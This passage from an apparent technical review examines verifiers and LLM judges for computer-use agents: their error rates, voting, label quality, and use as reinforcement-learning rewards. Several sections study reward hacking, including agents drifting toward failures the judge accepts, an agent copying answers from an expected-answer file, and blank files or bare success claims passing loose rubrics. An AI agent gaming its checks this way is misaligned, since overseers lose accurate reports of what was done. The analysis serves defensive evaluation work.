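The Universal Verifier also had to become more lenient. At one point it failed runs over remarks such as an unsupported statement that most Coursera courses can be audited for free. The human expert responded by adding a general rule that separates minor faults from critical ones. The AI research agent later added a test of whether a reasonable user would call the output useful, and a list of faults that never justify a failure, such as approximate walking times. These changes corrected more than ten false negatives. However, usefulness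 is a weaker standard than completion, since a list of four hotels is useful to someone who asked for five even though the task is incomplete.

### Changes the user didn't ask for

A rubric describes what should happen, so side effects need a separate check. In the task of comparing shipping options for a coolant sensor, an agent could meet every criterion about costs and delivery times but also add the sensor to the cart.

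Evidence selection can make the problem worse. The Universal Verifier chooses screenshots by their relevance to each criterion, so it might miss one that shows only an unexpected item in the cart. A separate pass looks for changes the agent made that the user didn't request. It adds a penalty only if no criterion already covers the change, so the agent doesn't lose points twice.

The verifier must also decide whether a change should fail the run. Human annotators for *CUARewardBench* treated a side effect as harmful if someone would have to do extra work to undo it, and ignored redundant clicks that changed nothing important. By that test, the sensor in the cart counts as harmful, because the user has to remove it. Failing the comparison for it seems harsh, since that takes only a few seconds, whereas an unwanted warranty costs money. Some shops show the shipping cost only after the customer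 adds a product to the cart. In that case, adding it is part of the task, and the agent should remove it afterwards.

Side effects were rare in the benchmark runs that Rosset and colleagues analysed. Depending on the agent and benchmark, the Universal Verifier detected 2 to 20 side effects per thousand runs, compared with 404 to 1,078 hallucinations. These counts exclude anything the verifier missed, and many of the tasks involved looking up information. Agents that edit documents or manage accounts have more opportunities to cause lasting damage. The side-effect check takes only one model call, so it's worth including even if it seldom changes a verdict.

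### Voting and abstaining

A judge may give different verdicts on the same run, so some verifiers ask it several times. The Universal Verifier can repeat its final steps, then take the median process score and the majority outcome. If each of three independent calls is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

For $p = 0.8$ this gives about 90%, but for $p = 0.4$ it gives only 35%. Voting therefore corrects occasional mistakes, but makes a mistake that the judge makes most of the time even more likely to decide the result. Peng and colleagues tested majority voting on individual criteria and found that it improved reliability, with smaller gains from each additional vote.

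Repeated calls to one model are far from independent. When Yang and colleagues required four calls to agree on success, ZeroGUI's recall fell only from 61.7% to 51.1%. If the calls had been independent and equally likely to pass every successful run, recall would have dropped to $0.617^4$, or about 14%. The four calls evidently tended to give the same answer, which would include the same mistakes.

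Combining different judges should help more. *CUARewardBench* tested a panel of three, made from two models and two prompts. The table gives the number of runs, calculated from the published rates:

| Rule | Successes passed | Successes failed | Successes undecided | Failures passed | Failures failed | Failures undecided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One judge, GLM-4.5V with the stricter prompt | 107 | 32 | 0 | 22 | 111 | 0 |
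| Majority of three | 120 | 19 | 0 | 27 | 106 | 0 |
| Verdict only if all three agree | 79 | 6 | 54 | 9 | 84 | 40 |

The majority vote reduced false negatives but slightly increased false positives, because one panel member used the more lenient prompt. Requiring agreement sharply reduced both kinds of error but left 94 of the 272 runs without a verdict. Counting those 94 as failures would keep false positives at 9 but raise false negatives from 6 to 60.

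Sun and colleagues' *VeriCUA* shows the same effect with repeated checks. One rule, which kept any verdict that no other check contradicted and abstained otherwise, wrongly failed two runs. Majority voting, which counted every abstention as a vote for failure, wrongly failed at least 20. The two rules produced nearly the same number of false positives.

A panel can also treat some findings as decisive. In the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), which describes a mobile agent, one evaluator examines the final state, another the milestones and a third the overall path. If the final-state evaluator can't read the final state, it abstains, and the run remains undetermined unless the other two agree. But if any evaluator detects a safety violation, the run fails without a vote. A majority vote could overrule an evaluator that noticed a deleted file, even though it may be the only one that looked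 in the right place.

Whether an undecided run should count as a failure depends on how the verdict will be used. When a verifier chooses among several attempts, it can safely pass over an undecided one if another has clearly succeeded. If a run that was meant to make a payment is undecided, the agent should also treat the payment as unconfirmed, because wrongly telling the user that it went through could harm them.

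How undecided runs are counted can distort a benchmark score. If 50 of 100 runs pass, 30 fail and 20 remain undecided, counting the undecided runs as failures gives a success rate of 50%, but the verdicts are consistent with any rate from 50% to 70%. Reporting both limits is more informative, especially when comparing agents, because one agent may leave clearer evidence than another. In training data, labelling undecided runs as failures would teach a model that some correct runs are wrong.

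## Testing the verifier before relying on it

Researchers measure a verifier's error rates by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Those rates may not hold for harder runs or other platforms, and ordinary runs may include few of the small, decisive mistakes that matter most to a user. Researchers therefore also test verifiers on deliberately difficult runs and on correct work to which they have added mistakes.

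### Agreement with human labels

Rosset and colleagues published a test set called CUAVerifierBench along with the Universal Verifier. It combines the 140 runs that their own experts labelled with the 106 that Browserbase's annotators labelled. The expert runs come from WebTailBench and the others from Online-Mind2Web, and the web agent Fara-7B produced all of them. The table shows how well each verifier's outcome verdicts matched the labels:

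| Verifier and backbone | Expert runs: kappa | FPR | FNR | Browserbase runs: kappa | FPR | FNR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

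The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa and the fewest false passes on both sets, but it rejects about three in ten successful runs. On the Browserbase runs, every other verifier in the table rejects fewer successful runs but passes between 26% and 60% of the failed ones.

The newer backbone mostly made the older judges stricter, and WebJudge's kappa on the expert runs fell. The rubric-writer ablation gives better evidence that the Universal Verifier's lead comes from its design, because it tests the verifier on the older models. With o4-mini, the verifier's kappa on the expert runs was 0.59, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge on the same model, and both of the verifier's error rates were lower. With GPT-4o, the verifier's kappa was 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge.

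The Browserbase figures are the better guide to how the verifier will do elsewhere, because Rosset and colleagues developed it on the expert runs.

### The claim of human-level agreement

Rosset and colleagues also say that the Universal Verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. We can check this with the Browserbase labels because the annotators worked in two stages. At least two people first judged each run using the task, the recording and the verifier's rubric without its scores. They then saw the verifier's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed.

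| | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing the verdict |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs labelled as successes, of 106 | 29 | 17 |
| Verifier's FNR | 62% | 35% |
| Verifier's FPR | 5% | 4% |
| Kappa between verifier and labels | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Kappa between two annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The first row is calculated from the published rates. Those rates also imply that the verifier passed 15 runs, 11 of which counted as successes in both stages. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from annotators changing their labels from success to failure on runs the verifier had rejected.

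The published claim compares the verifier's kappa of 0.58, which also uses the second-stage labels, with the annotators' 0.53 to 0.57. The 0.58 is an average over three runs of the verifier, which may be why it differs from 0.63. Against the first-stage labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between annotators. Even that comparison gives the verifier an advantage, because it is scored against a label that combines several opinions and should be less noisy than one person's judgment.

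After seeing the verifier's verdicts, annotators changed 34 of their roughly 200 outcome judgments, 33 of them to agree with the verifier. Some changes were clearly corrections. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly, and the annotator was inclined to trust the result, but a cheaper car was visible in the list. Other changes may have been deference to a confident explanation, and the data aren't enough to tell the two apart. Showing annotators a few deliberately wrong verdicts would help distinguish them, because annotators who are only correcting real mistakes should reject those verdicts.

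The first-stage labels weren't fully independent either. The annotators had the verifier's rubric, so both they and the verifier could miss a requirement that the rubric left out. The verifier does seem to find failures that people overlook on a first pass, but it reached human-level agreement only on labels it had already influenced.

### Why the share of successes matters

Error rates alone don't show how far to trust a pass. If a share $p$ of the runs succeeded, precision is

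$$\frac{p\,(1-\text{FNR})}{p\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

Suppose that an agent attempts 1,000 hard tasks and succeeds on 200. The table applies three pairs of error rates from CUAVerifierBench:

| Error rates | Successes passed | Failures passed | Precision | Reported success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FPR 0.45, FNR 0.24 (WebVoyager's judge, expert runs) | 152 | 360 | 30% | 51% |
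| FPR 0.01, FNR 0.32 (Universal Verifier, expert runs) | 136 | 8 | 94% | 14% |
| FPR 0.08, FNR 0.31 (Universal Verifier, Browserbase runs) | 138 | 64 | 68% | 20% |

With the first pair, seven out of ten runs that the judge passes are failures, which is a precision of 30%. If half the runs had succeeded, the same judge would have a precision of 63%, so a test on a balanced set can make a verifier look much more reliable than it will be on difficult tasks, where fewer runs succeed.

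In the last row, the reported success rate is almost exactly right because the 64 false passes and 62 missed successes nearly cancel out, but almost a third of the runs the verifier passed were failures.

The difference between 94% and 68% precision comes almost entirely from an FPR of 1% instead of 8%, and a small test can't measure such low rates reliably. The published rates imply that the expert set has only 59 failed runs. In one evaluation, the Universal Verifier passed none of them, but with so few runs, the 95% upper limit on its FPR is still about 5%. At that rate, precision in the example would be about 77%. To know a verifier's precision on hard tasks, users need several hundred labelled failures.

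Known error rates can also correct a benchmark score. If $s$ is the share of runs that the verifier passes, the true success rate is

$$p = \frac{s - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

The Universal Verifier passed 37.9% of Fara-7B's runs on WebVoyager. Correcting this with its two pairs of error rates gives an estimated true success rate of 55% or 49%, depending on the pair. WebVoyager's own judge passed 74.6%, and the same correction gives about 95% with one pair and 52% with the other. These estimates assume that error rates carry over from one benchmark to another, which is uncertain. They still show that if a judge passes about half of all failures, its pass rate gives little information about an agent's real success rate, even after correction.

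### Harder runs and other platforms

Judges of web agents were considerably less reliable in 2025. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 model judges against six experts' labels for 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks. None of the judges reached 70% precision. The benchmarks' own checking programs reached 83.8% precision but recognised only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. The experts also labelled unwanted side effects, and when a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time.

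*OSReward* extends such tests to Windows, Ubuntu, Android and the web. Annotators explored each environment before writing tasks, and colleagues removed ambiguous or impossible instructions. Agents from four model families then attempted the tasks. Three annotators labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers decided the quarter of runs on which the annotators disagreed. Labelling took about 800 hours. The final set has 440 successful runs and 579 failed ones, and some runs are 100 steps long.

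All 27 judges in the test used the same prompt. They received the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions, but no rubric for the task. The table gives a selection, with the published recall figures converted into error rates:

| Judge | All runs: accuracy | FPR | FNR | Hard runs: accuracy | FPR | FNR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11% | 9% | 69.7% | 30% | 30% |
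| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12% | 8% | 67.3% | 32% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 20% | 3% | 57.0% | 56% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 8% | 27% | 63.0% | 23% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.0% | 45% | 1% | 31.4% | 98% | 2% |
| Always "failure" | 56.8% | 0% | 100% | 69.7% | 0% | 100% |

The hard subset has 284 runs, 70% of which are failures. Annotators had disagreed on most of the 284. Claude Opus 4.8 was only as accurate on this subset as a judge that fails every run, but it still told successes from failures fairly well. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on successful runs and its accuracy on failed runs, was 69.7%, compared with 50% for that judge. The subset was meant to be difficult, so these error rates don't describe ordinary use.

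Verifiers can also rank differently on balanced accuracy than on accuracy. *VeriCUA*, the verifier by Sun and colleagues, reached 73.1% accuracy on the hard runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than any of the 27 single-call judges, but its balanced accuracy of 69.2% was slightly below that of Opus 4.8.

GPT-5.2 is one of the strictest models in the test, with error rates close to those of the Universal Verifier on the Browserbase runs. The Universal Verifier runs on GPT-5.2, so its tendency to reject good runs may come partly from the model rather than from its rubrics.

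Most other judges err in the opposite direction, by accepting incomplete tasks. These mistakes make up two thirds of all errors in *OSReward*. The text record of the agent's reasoning and actions seems to be a major reason. Removing it from the judge's input lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge received moved accuracy by less than half a point. One simple test is therefore to add a confident closing message to a failed run and see whether the verdict changes.

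*CUARewardBench* is narrower because its OSWorld runs all have fewer than 25 steps, and it excludes tasks that no agent solved or that at least eight of the ten agent configurations solved. It is therefore good for comparing judges on moderately difficult desktop tasks, but provides little evidence about long runs. In the 2026 version, the panel that must agree unanimously has a precision of 88.0%, and 95.3% of the runs it marks as failures are real failures. Both figures are close to those from 2025.

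Neither benchmark tests whether a judge can investigate an application. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, do this by repeating an agent's recorded actions on a fresh machine until it reaches the same final state. The judge can then inspect that state with tools. The benchmark has 516 runs in total, 104 of them from OSWorld's office tasks. To stop judges from using length as a clue, the researchers favoured long successful runs and short failed ones. These are the F1 scores on the office tasks:

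| Model | Access to the application | PowerPoint | Word | Excel |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | No | 45.1 | 48.4 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 76.3 | 72.2 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 58.4 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 83.1 | 78.6 | 79.7 |

Across the benchmark's three domains (office, web search and data systems), access to tools raised F1 from 59.0% to 72.4% for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5% to 77.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The office figures probably overstate the value of active investigation. The judges without tools appear to work mainly from a record of the agent's actions, so some of the gain may come from seeing the finished document. The sets are also small, with 24 runs for Word.

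More reasoning didn't reliably help the judges with tools. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0% overall at medium reasoning effort and 73.8% at high effort. Allowing more rounds of interaction with the application improved the results, especially for Word and PowerPoint.

### When the labels are wrong

When a verifier disagrees with the reference label, the label may be wrong. The reviewers for *OSReward* corrected 18 wrong labels during a second review of 373 difficult candidates for the hard subset, even though three people had already judged each run.

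Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the experts for *AgentRewardBench* had labelled as successes, and judged 8 to be failures. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a screenshot of a desktop, but it chose one with a screenshot of a phone. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be between about 14% and 44%. They also applied their own definition of success, so some of the eight may be differences of interpretation. If the share of 8 in 30 held for the whole benchmark, a perfect verifier would appear to wrongly reject 27% of the runs labelled successes.

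The labels that programs produce have similar problems. Sun and colleagues examined 814 recorded runs from AndroidWorld, OSWorld and WebArena and found 81 where *VeriCUA*'s firm verdict contradicted the official program's. A model from a different family then judged these 81 runs without seeing either verdict. It agreed with *VeriCUA* on 51 and with the program on 20, and was inconclusive on 10. This suggests that at least 6% of the program's labels are wrong, if the second model is right. A human check would be stronger evidence, because two models can make the same mistake.

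In a separate test on live OSWorld machines, Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of their verifier's 28 apparent false positives to errors in the official program. Correcting those labels would lower its FPR from 13.9% to about 5.5%. This kind of audit favours the verifier, though, because it rechecks only runs on which the verifier and the program disagreed, so it misses any mistakes they share. A fairer audit would also recheck a random sample of the runs on which they agreed.

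Before comparing error rates, testers also need to make sure that the labels and the verifier define success the same way. *OSReward*, for example, counts a correct answer as a failure if the agent didn't obtain or check it in the application. A verifier that checks only whether the user got the right answer would pass that run, and the mismatch with the label wouldn't be a mistake by the verifier.

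### Spoiling correct work

Another test starts from a correct result, changes one important detail and checks whether the verifier detects the error. At Scale AI, Shi and colleagues had coding models write 603 checking programs for office tasks. All of them gave full marks to the reference answer, but when the researchers tested 38 of them this way, none failed a document whose most important number was wrong.

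Twenty-five of the programs still gave full marks, so they had no working check for that number. The other 13 detected the error, but their total scores fell by only 0.4% to 10.7% because the number carried little weight. The first group needs a new criterion, and the second needs its existing criterion made a hard requirement.

This test detects only excessive leniency. A verifier that failed everything would pass it easily, so the tester also needs correct results that look different from the reference. For the VS Code task of setting the current user's line length to 50, a small set of cases might be:

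| Final state | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| The user's line-length option is 50 | Success |
| The same, but the agent edited settings.json directly | Success |
| The user's line-length option is 500 | Failure |
| A related option is 50, and the line length is unchanged | Failure |
| The line length is 50 only in the current project's settings | Failure |
| Nothing has changed since the start, when the line length was 80 | Failure |

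If the verifier reads only a recording, changing the instruction may be easier than changing the screenshots. Song and colleagues changed instructions to create failures for ExeVRM.

Testing the verifier on a correct result can also reveal that it isn't receiving all the evidence. For one financial memo, Scale's judge scored the reference answer only 0.5. The software that prepared the memo for the judge had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. The judge still marked the chart criteria as met, but noted that it could not verify the data. When the researchers added a vision model to read the charts, the reference score rose to 0.98. The new version also detected a chart bar that showed a loss as a gain, and scored that submission 0.35.

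A verifier should also give the same verdict each time it judges the same input. Scale's judge gave three identical files different scores, but all were below 0.2, so the variation would matter little for a pass/fail verdict with a pass mark of 0.5. It would matter more if a training method used the scores to rank attempts. In *OSReward*, repeating the judgment with some randomness in the model's output changed 6% to 9% of the verdicts but left overall accuracy about the same, so a report that gives only average accuracy would not show this instability.

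### Empty and copied work

Loose criteria can reward an agent that hasn't done the task. Shi and colleagues found that if a rubric mainly checks whether a file exists, a blank template or the unedited original can score over 80%. Checks for certain words or numbers may pass even when the table or explanation that gives them meaning is missing. A check for overlap with expected wording can reward text copied from the instruction.

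Comparing an agent's work with a reference file has a related weakness. In one task, the agent had to turn messy data into a spreadsheet, a report and a set of slides. Most of the score came from matching expected figures, and the rubric counted the same figures again in each document. An agent could therefore earn most of the points by reproducing those figures without cleaning the data. Shi and colleagues changed the verifier to recompute the results from the submitted work, and merged the repeated criteria.

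In another task, an agent opened the file with the expected answers and copied them into two financial reports. The finished documents were correct, so a better rubric for the result would not have caught the copying. The verifier needs the record of the agent's actions, and the agent should not be able to open the answer file.

Testers can look for the simpler weaknesses before any agent finds them by separately submitting an empty file, the untouched starting file, the text of the instruction and an unlabelled list of the expected numbers. If any of these passes, the criteria need revising. For a GUI task, the equivalent test is a run in which the agent does nothing and then reports success.

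### Letting an AI agent redesign the verifier

Once a verifier has a test set, an AI agent can try to improve the verifier's score on it. Rosset and colleagues tried this in two experiments with the AI research agent that revised the Universal Verifier's prompts. In one, they removed about 2,000 lines of prompts but kept the code and told the agent the main design principles. The agent could change the prompts, run the verifier on the expert set and study the errors. A second agent checked that the first wasn't copying test examples into the prompts.

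The agent's kappa levelled off at around 0.55 after roughly a day of work, while the human expert had reached about 0.7 in three weeks. Rosset and colleagues describe this as 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time, though 0.55 is closer to 80% of 0.7. The agent also began with the design principles that the expert had spent those weeks discovering. It tended to adjust thresholds or add wording for individual failures, while the expert's largest gains came from broader changes.

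In the other experiment, the agent started from the expert's finished prompts and eventually exceeded the expert's best kappa. It kept four sets of changes and initially rejected six. It noticed that the judge often ignored rules buried in the long prompt, so it added a required field in which the judge had to go through certain rules by name before giving a verdict.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was real. Several of the agent's rejections under the rule against raising the false positive rate depended on one or two runs. The published percentages imply that only 34 runs in the set were process failures, so one more false positive raised the rate by about three points.

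Random variation, which had already inflated one of the agent's results, could also explain part of the gain in kappa. Across repeated tests of the unchanged Universal Verifier, kappa had a standard deviation of about 0.03. With that much noise, the best of 11 equally good versions would score about 0.05 above the average by luck. The agent also used the same 140 runs throughout. The second agent could prevent it from copying examples, but not from writing general rules that happened to suit those runs.

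A better procedure would let the agent work on one set of runs and withhold another until the end. The 106 Browserbase runs could be the withheld set, preferably with the labels that annotators gave before seeing the verifier's verdict. Running the old and new verifiers several times on this set would show whether the difference between them was larger than the noise.

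## Using verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning

A verifier that supplies training rewards may judge thousands of runs, and its verdicts change the agent before anyone has checked them. Its errors therefore affect what the agent learns, whereas a wrong verdict in a benchmark only distorts a score.

### One round of training

Most of the training experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One round has four steps:

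1. The agent attempts the same task $G$ times from the same starting state. It picks its actions with some randomness, so the runs differ.
2. The verifier gives each run $i$ a reward $R_i$, usually 0 or 1.
3. The training system compares each reward with the others in the group. The result is the run's advantage, $A_i = (R_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation.
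4. The system makes the agent's outputs more likely if they came from a run with a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage was negative.

Every step of a run gets the same advantage, so a pointless click in a successful run gets the same credit as the decisive one. The system limits how much a single training round can change the agent. Many versions also penalise the agent for moving away from the original model, which should slow any drift towards behaviour that the verifier wrongly accepts.

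Suppose that an agent attempts a task four times and succeeds once. The advantages depend on the verdicts as follows:

| Verdicts | Successful run | Wrongly passed run | Each other failed run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All correct | +1.73 | – | −0.58 |
| One failed run also passes | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| The success is missed | 0 | – | 0 |
| The success is missed and one failed run passes | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

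When the verifier marks the only successful attempt in a group of four as a failure, all four get the same reward and the agent learns nothing from them. A false positive is worse, because training then encourages a failed attempt as strongly as the successful one. If both errors occur in the same group, the agent learns to avoid the actions that succeeded.

If $k$ of the $G$ runs in a group pass, each passing run gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each failing run gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. A lone pass therefore gets an advantage of 1.73 in a group of four and 7.9 in a group of 64, the size Yang and colleagues used for ZeroGUI. So false positives have the most influence on hard tasks, where few runs pass.

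False positives can also create a signal where there should be none. ZeroGUI drops tasks on which all runs pass or all fail, since these have no advantages to learn from. AdaptRubric's results on OGRBench imply an FPR of roughly 18% with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. At that rate, if errors are independent, 55% of groups of four runs on a task the agent never solves will contain a false positive, as will practically every group of 64. The task then stays in training, and everything the agent learns from it comes from the verifier's errors.

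Errors in a shared rubric have a different effect because GRPO only compares runs of the same task. A phantom criterion that all four runs fail leaves the agent unchanged, but a faulty criterion that only some runs fail can distort training. If a rubric for the VS Code task wrongly requires the Settings editor, a run that correctly edits settings.json gets a lower reward than one that uses the editor, and training discourages a valid method.

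### Constant errors weaken the signal

Let $p$ be the share of runs that really succeed. Successful runs pass with probability $1-\text{FNR}$ and failed runs with probability FPR, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r] = p(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + (1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR})\,p.$$

Li and colleagues derive the same expression in their OS-Themis paper. If FPR and FNR stay constant and add up to less than 1, the average reward rises whenever true success rises. The errors only flatten the slope of reward against true success. For AdaptRubric with Gemini 3 Flash, the slope on OGRBench is about 0.82, so a 10-point rise in true success raises the average reward by 8.2 points. For WebVoyager's original judge on the expert-labelled web runs, the slope is 0.31, so the same rise adds only 3.1 points.

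Li and colleagues use this result to justify a strict verifier. Making a verifier stricter lowers both the FPR and recall, and the slope steepens if the FPR falls more than recall. Their ablation narrowly meets this condition. Adding the fault-finding Reviewer to OS-Themis lowered recall by 6.1 points and, based on the published precision, the FPR by about 8.3 points, so the slope rose from 0.74 to 0.76. The milder Reviewer gives almost the same slope.

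The slope also describes GRPO imperfectly, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which changes the size of the updates. But the derivation's main weakness is that it assumes constant error rates.

### When the agent learns what the verifier accepts

The FPR is an average over the failures that an agent produces, and training changes which failures those are. If the error rates can change with the agent, the gradient of the expected reward, which is the direction in which training pushes, has three parts:

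$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[\hat r] = (1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR})\,\nabla p \;+\; (1-p)\,\nabla \text{FPR} \;-\; p\,\nabla \text{FNR}.$$

Using a verifier's verdicts as rewards can reinforce real success, failures that the verifier accepts, and behaviour that makes successes easier to recognise. This last effect is usually harmless. For example, the agent may learn to leave the finished result on the screen.

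Suppose that a verifier checks only whether some option in VS Code now shows 50. The numbers below are invented, but they show how a verifier can look good at the start and still fail:

| Result of the run | Chance of passing | Share of runs before training | Share of runs after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Line length set to 50 | 88% | 20% | 20% |
| A related option set to 50 | 95% | 2% | 50% |
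| Any other failure | 5% | 78% | 30% |

During training, the false positive rate rises from 7% to 61% and the average reward rises from 0.23 to 0.67, although the agent succeeds no more often than before. The wrong option gets slightly more reward than the right one, so more training of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake. Labelled runs from before training wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it was rare in them. Developers need to label runs from later in training, or use a second check that the agent isn't trained on.

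Li and colleagues warn in their discussion of ethics that an agent may find screens or actions that exploit gaps in the judging model's reasoning and earn high rewards without completing the task.

In ZeroGUI, training seems to have made the agent UI-TARS-7B-DPO less likely to report that a task is impossible. Thirty of OSWorld's 369 tasks can't be carried out, and the agent should say so. The published success rates imply that it did this on about 27 of the 30 before training and about 21 afterwards, while it solved more of the feasible tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that false positives may have made the agent overconfident, or that the judge lacked the software knowledge to recognise an impossible task. They had already added impossible tasks to the training set to counter the problem. In a smaller experiment, leaving those tasks out lowered success on the impossible test tasks from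 41.3% to 22.1%.

In *VeriCUA*, a paper on a judge that learns what to check, Wang and colleagues logged every verdict while an agent trained on OSWorld and compared it with the official program's. The judge agreed with the program on 81.4% of runs and had a false negative rate of 4.6%. Even if every run had succeeded, missed successes and unresolved verdicts could explain only about 5 of the 18.6 points of disagreement, so at least 13% of all verdicts must have been false positives. The agent still improved, so a fairly high rate of false positives doesn't always ruin training. But the researchers don't report whether that rate rose as the agent changed, which would be the clearest sign that the agent was exploiting the judge.

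### AdaptRubric on MobileWorld

Xiong and colleagues trained the same phone agent, MAI-UI-8B, with four verifiers and kept the other settings fixed. They tested it on MobileWorld. Every success rate matches a whole number of its 117 tasks that use only the graphical interface:

| Verifier used for training | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (untrained agent) | 19.70% | 23 |
| ZeroGUI | 22.22% | 26 |
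| OS-Themis | 22.22% | 26 |
| DigiRL | 23.08% | 27 |
| AdaptRubric | 23.93% ± 0.85 | 28 ± 1 |

AdaptRubric leads the other verifiers by one or two tasks, and its stated uncertainty is one task. With 117 tasks, chance alone gives each score a standard error of nearly four points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AdaptRubric trains better agents than DigiRL's single fixed prompt.

The untrained score also comes from a different paper, *ClawGUI* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training software Xiong and colleagues used. Differences in how the two groups ran the test could account for part of the 4.23-point gain.

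Neither paper reports separate training and test tasks for MobileWorld, so the agents were probably tested on the same tasks they trained on. AdaptRubric's rubric bank also came partly from MobileWorld runs. The results are therefore stronger evidence that agents can improve on practised tasks than that they can handle new ones.

These results suggest that training can tolerate a lot of noise in the rewards. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the judge in this experiment, AdaptRubric had a false positive rate of about 18% and a false negative rate of about 14% on OGRBench. If those rates held on MobileWorld, where the agent initially failed four tasks in five, nearly half of the rewarded runs would have been failures.

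### A trained judge on OSWorld

Wang and colleagues trained an agent on 206 OSWorld tasks that each use one application. They held back 74 tasks that use several applications. Their measure is Pass@4, the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in four attempts. The table converts the published percentages into tasks:

| Source of rewards | Practised tasks (206) | Held-out tasks (74) | All (280) | Pass@4 |
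|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (untrained agent) | 110 | 13 | 123 | 43.93% |
| ZeroGUI | 112 | 15 | 127 | 45.36% |
| *VeriCUA* with an untrained judge | 113 | 15 | 128 | 45.71% |
| *VeriCUA* with the trained judge | 115 | 17 | 132 | 47.14% |

The reported gains of 3.21 points overall and 5.40 points on held-out tasks are relative to the untrained agent. The agent trained with rewards from the trained judge solves four more tasks overall, and two more on the held-out set, than the one trained with rewards from the same judge before its own training. The ranking fits the judges' accuracy, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. Pass@4 also doesn't measure how reliably the agent solves a task, because one success in four attempts counts the same as four.

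The judge was trained on the official programs' verdicts on 280 OSWorld tasks, apparently the same 280 the agent was trained on. The agent was not trained on the held-out tasks, so its gain there is still evidence of transfer. But the experiment doesn't show how well the method works where no official program exists to provide verdicts for training the judge.

### ZeroGUI and OS-Themis

ZeroGUI has a VLM write the training tasks, so it needs neither human instructions nor official checks. The full method raised UI-TARS-7B-DPO's success on OSWorld from 17.7% to 20.2%, but part of that training used the test tasks themselves, with the judge's verdicts as rewards. After training on generated tasks alone, success was 18.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The gain from generated tasks alone was clearer on the feasible tasks, where success rose from 11.3% to 14.7%.

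Li and colleagues tested OS-Themis with a better separation of tasks. They trained agents on 96 generated Android tasks and tested them on AndroidWorld:

| Source of rewards | Qwen3-VL-4B agent | Qwen3-VL-8B agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (untrained agent) | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent, a judge trained for GUI tasks | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| ZeroGUI with Qwen3-VL-235B | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.9% | 53.4% |
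| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.3% | 54.7% |

With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judging model, which is no larger than the agent, OS-Themis trained better agents than ZeroGUI did with a judging model almost 30 times as large. The two verifiers have nearly the same overall accuracy on OGRBench, but they make different errors on its Android runs. ZeroGUI passed 23 of 90 failed runs and missed 10 of 98 successes, while OS-Themis passed 6 failures and missed 21 successes. OS-Themis, which had fewer false positives, produced the better agents although it missed more successes.

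The number of training tasks mattered too. After one pass through 1,024 generated tasks, the 4B agent reached 55.6% on AndroidWorld, 10.3 points above its starting level. Li and colleagues call this a pilot study, and they changed some training settings along with the number of tasks.

The versions of ZeroGUI's judge that Yang and colleagues compared point to the same conclusion. Their published precision and recall fit a set with 47 successful runs, which gives these counts:

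| Judge's input | Successes passed | Failures passed | Trained agent's success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All screenshots and the agent's reply | 35 | 44 | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 29 | 25 | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, with voting | 24 | 15 | 27.2% |

Each stricter version of the verifier found fewer successes, but training on its verdicts produced a better agent. The test covered only three applications (Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC), and the judge was weak by current standards. A verifier that already accepts few failed attempts might gain more from recognizing more of the successful ones than from becoming stricter.

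### Replacing the official program

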